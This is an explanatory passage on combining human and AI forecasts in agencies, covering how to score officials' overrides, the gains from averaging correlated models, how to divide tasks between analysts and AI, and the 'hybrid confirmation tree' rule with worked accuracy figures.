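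Scoring overrides mainly helps an agency decide whose overrides to trust and on which subjects. It may not teach anyone to forecast better, since feedback hardly helped Goldberg's judges. An agency should also score the cases where officials followed the machine. If the agency examines only overrides that went wrong, officials will learn that following it is safer, even when they know something important.

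Using several models helps, but by less than many buyers might expect. The average of n equally accurate forecasts has a typical error of

m × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n]

With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, averaging three models cuts the error by 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, which research cited by Spiro found more typical of people in a crowd, averaging three forecasts would cut it by 32%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd. In the venture tournament, however, every group of models did worse than the best single model. Nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would be best, so an average may still be the sensible choice. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that giving each forecaster different evidence prevents herding, which may help more than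 adding another model that reads the same news.

People and AI can also each handle a different part of a task, and both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results are better when they do. However, the first review found only three such experiments, and the second cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. In a ministry, analysts might supply facts from confidential sources while the AI estimates the probability.

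Under a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately, and a second person makes the decision only when the two disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the rule to two sets of geopolitical forecasts. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the rule is right 83% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If the AI improves to 90%, the rule reaches only 87%, and the agency would do better to follow the AI. The AI becomes more accurate than the rule when it is right about 84% of the time, so an agency that adopts such a rule has to keep measuring the AI's accuracy to know when to drop the rule.
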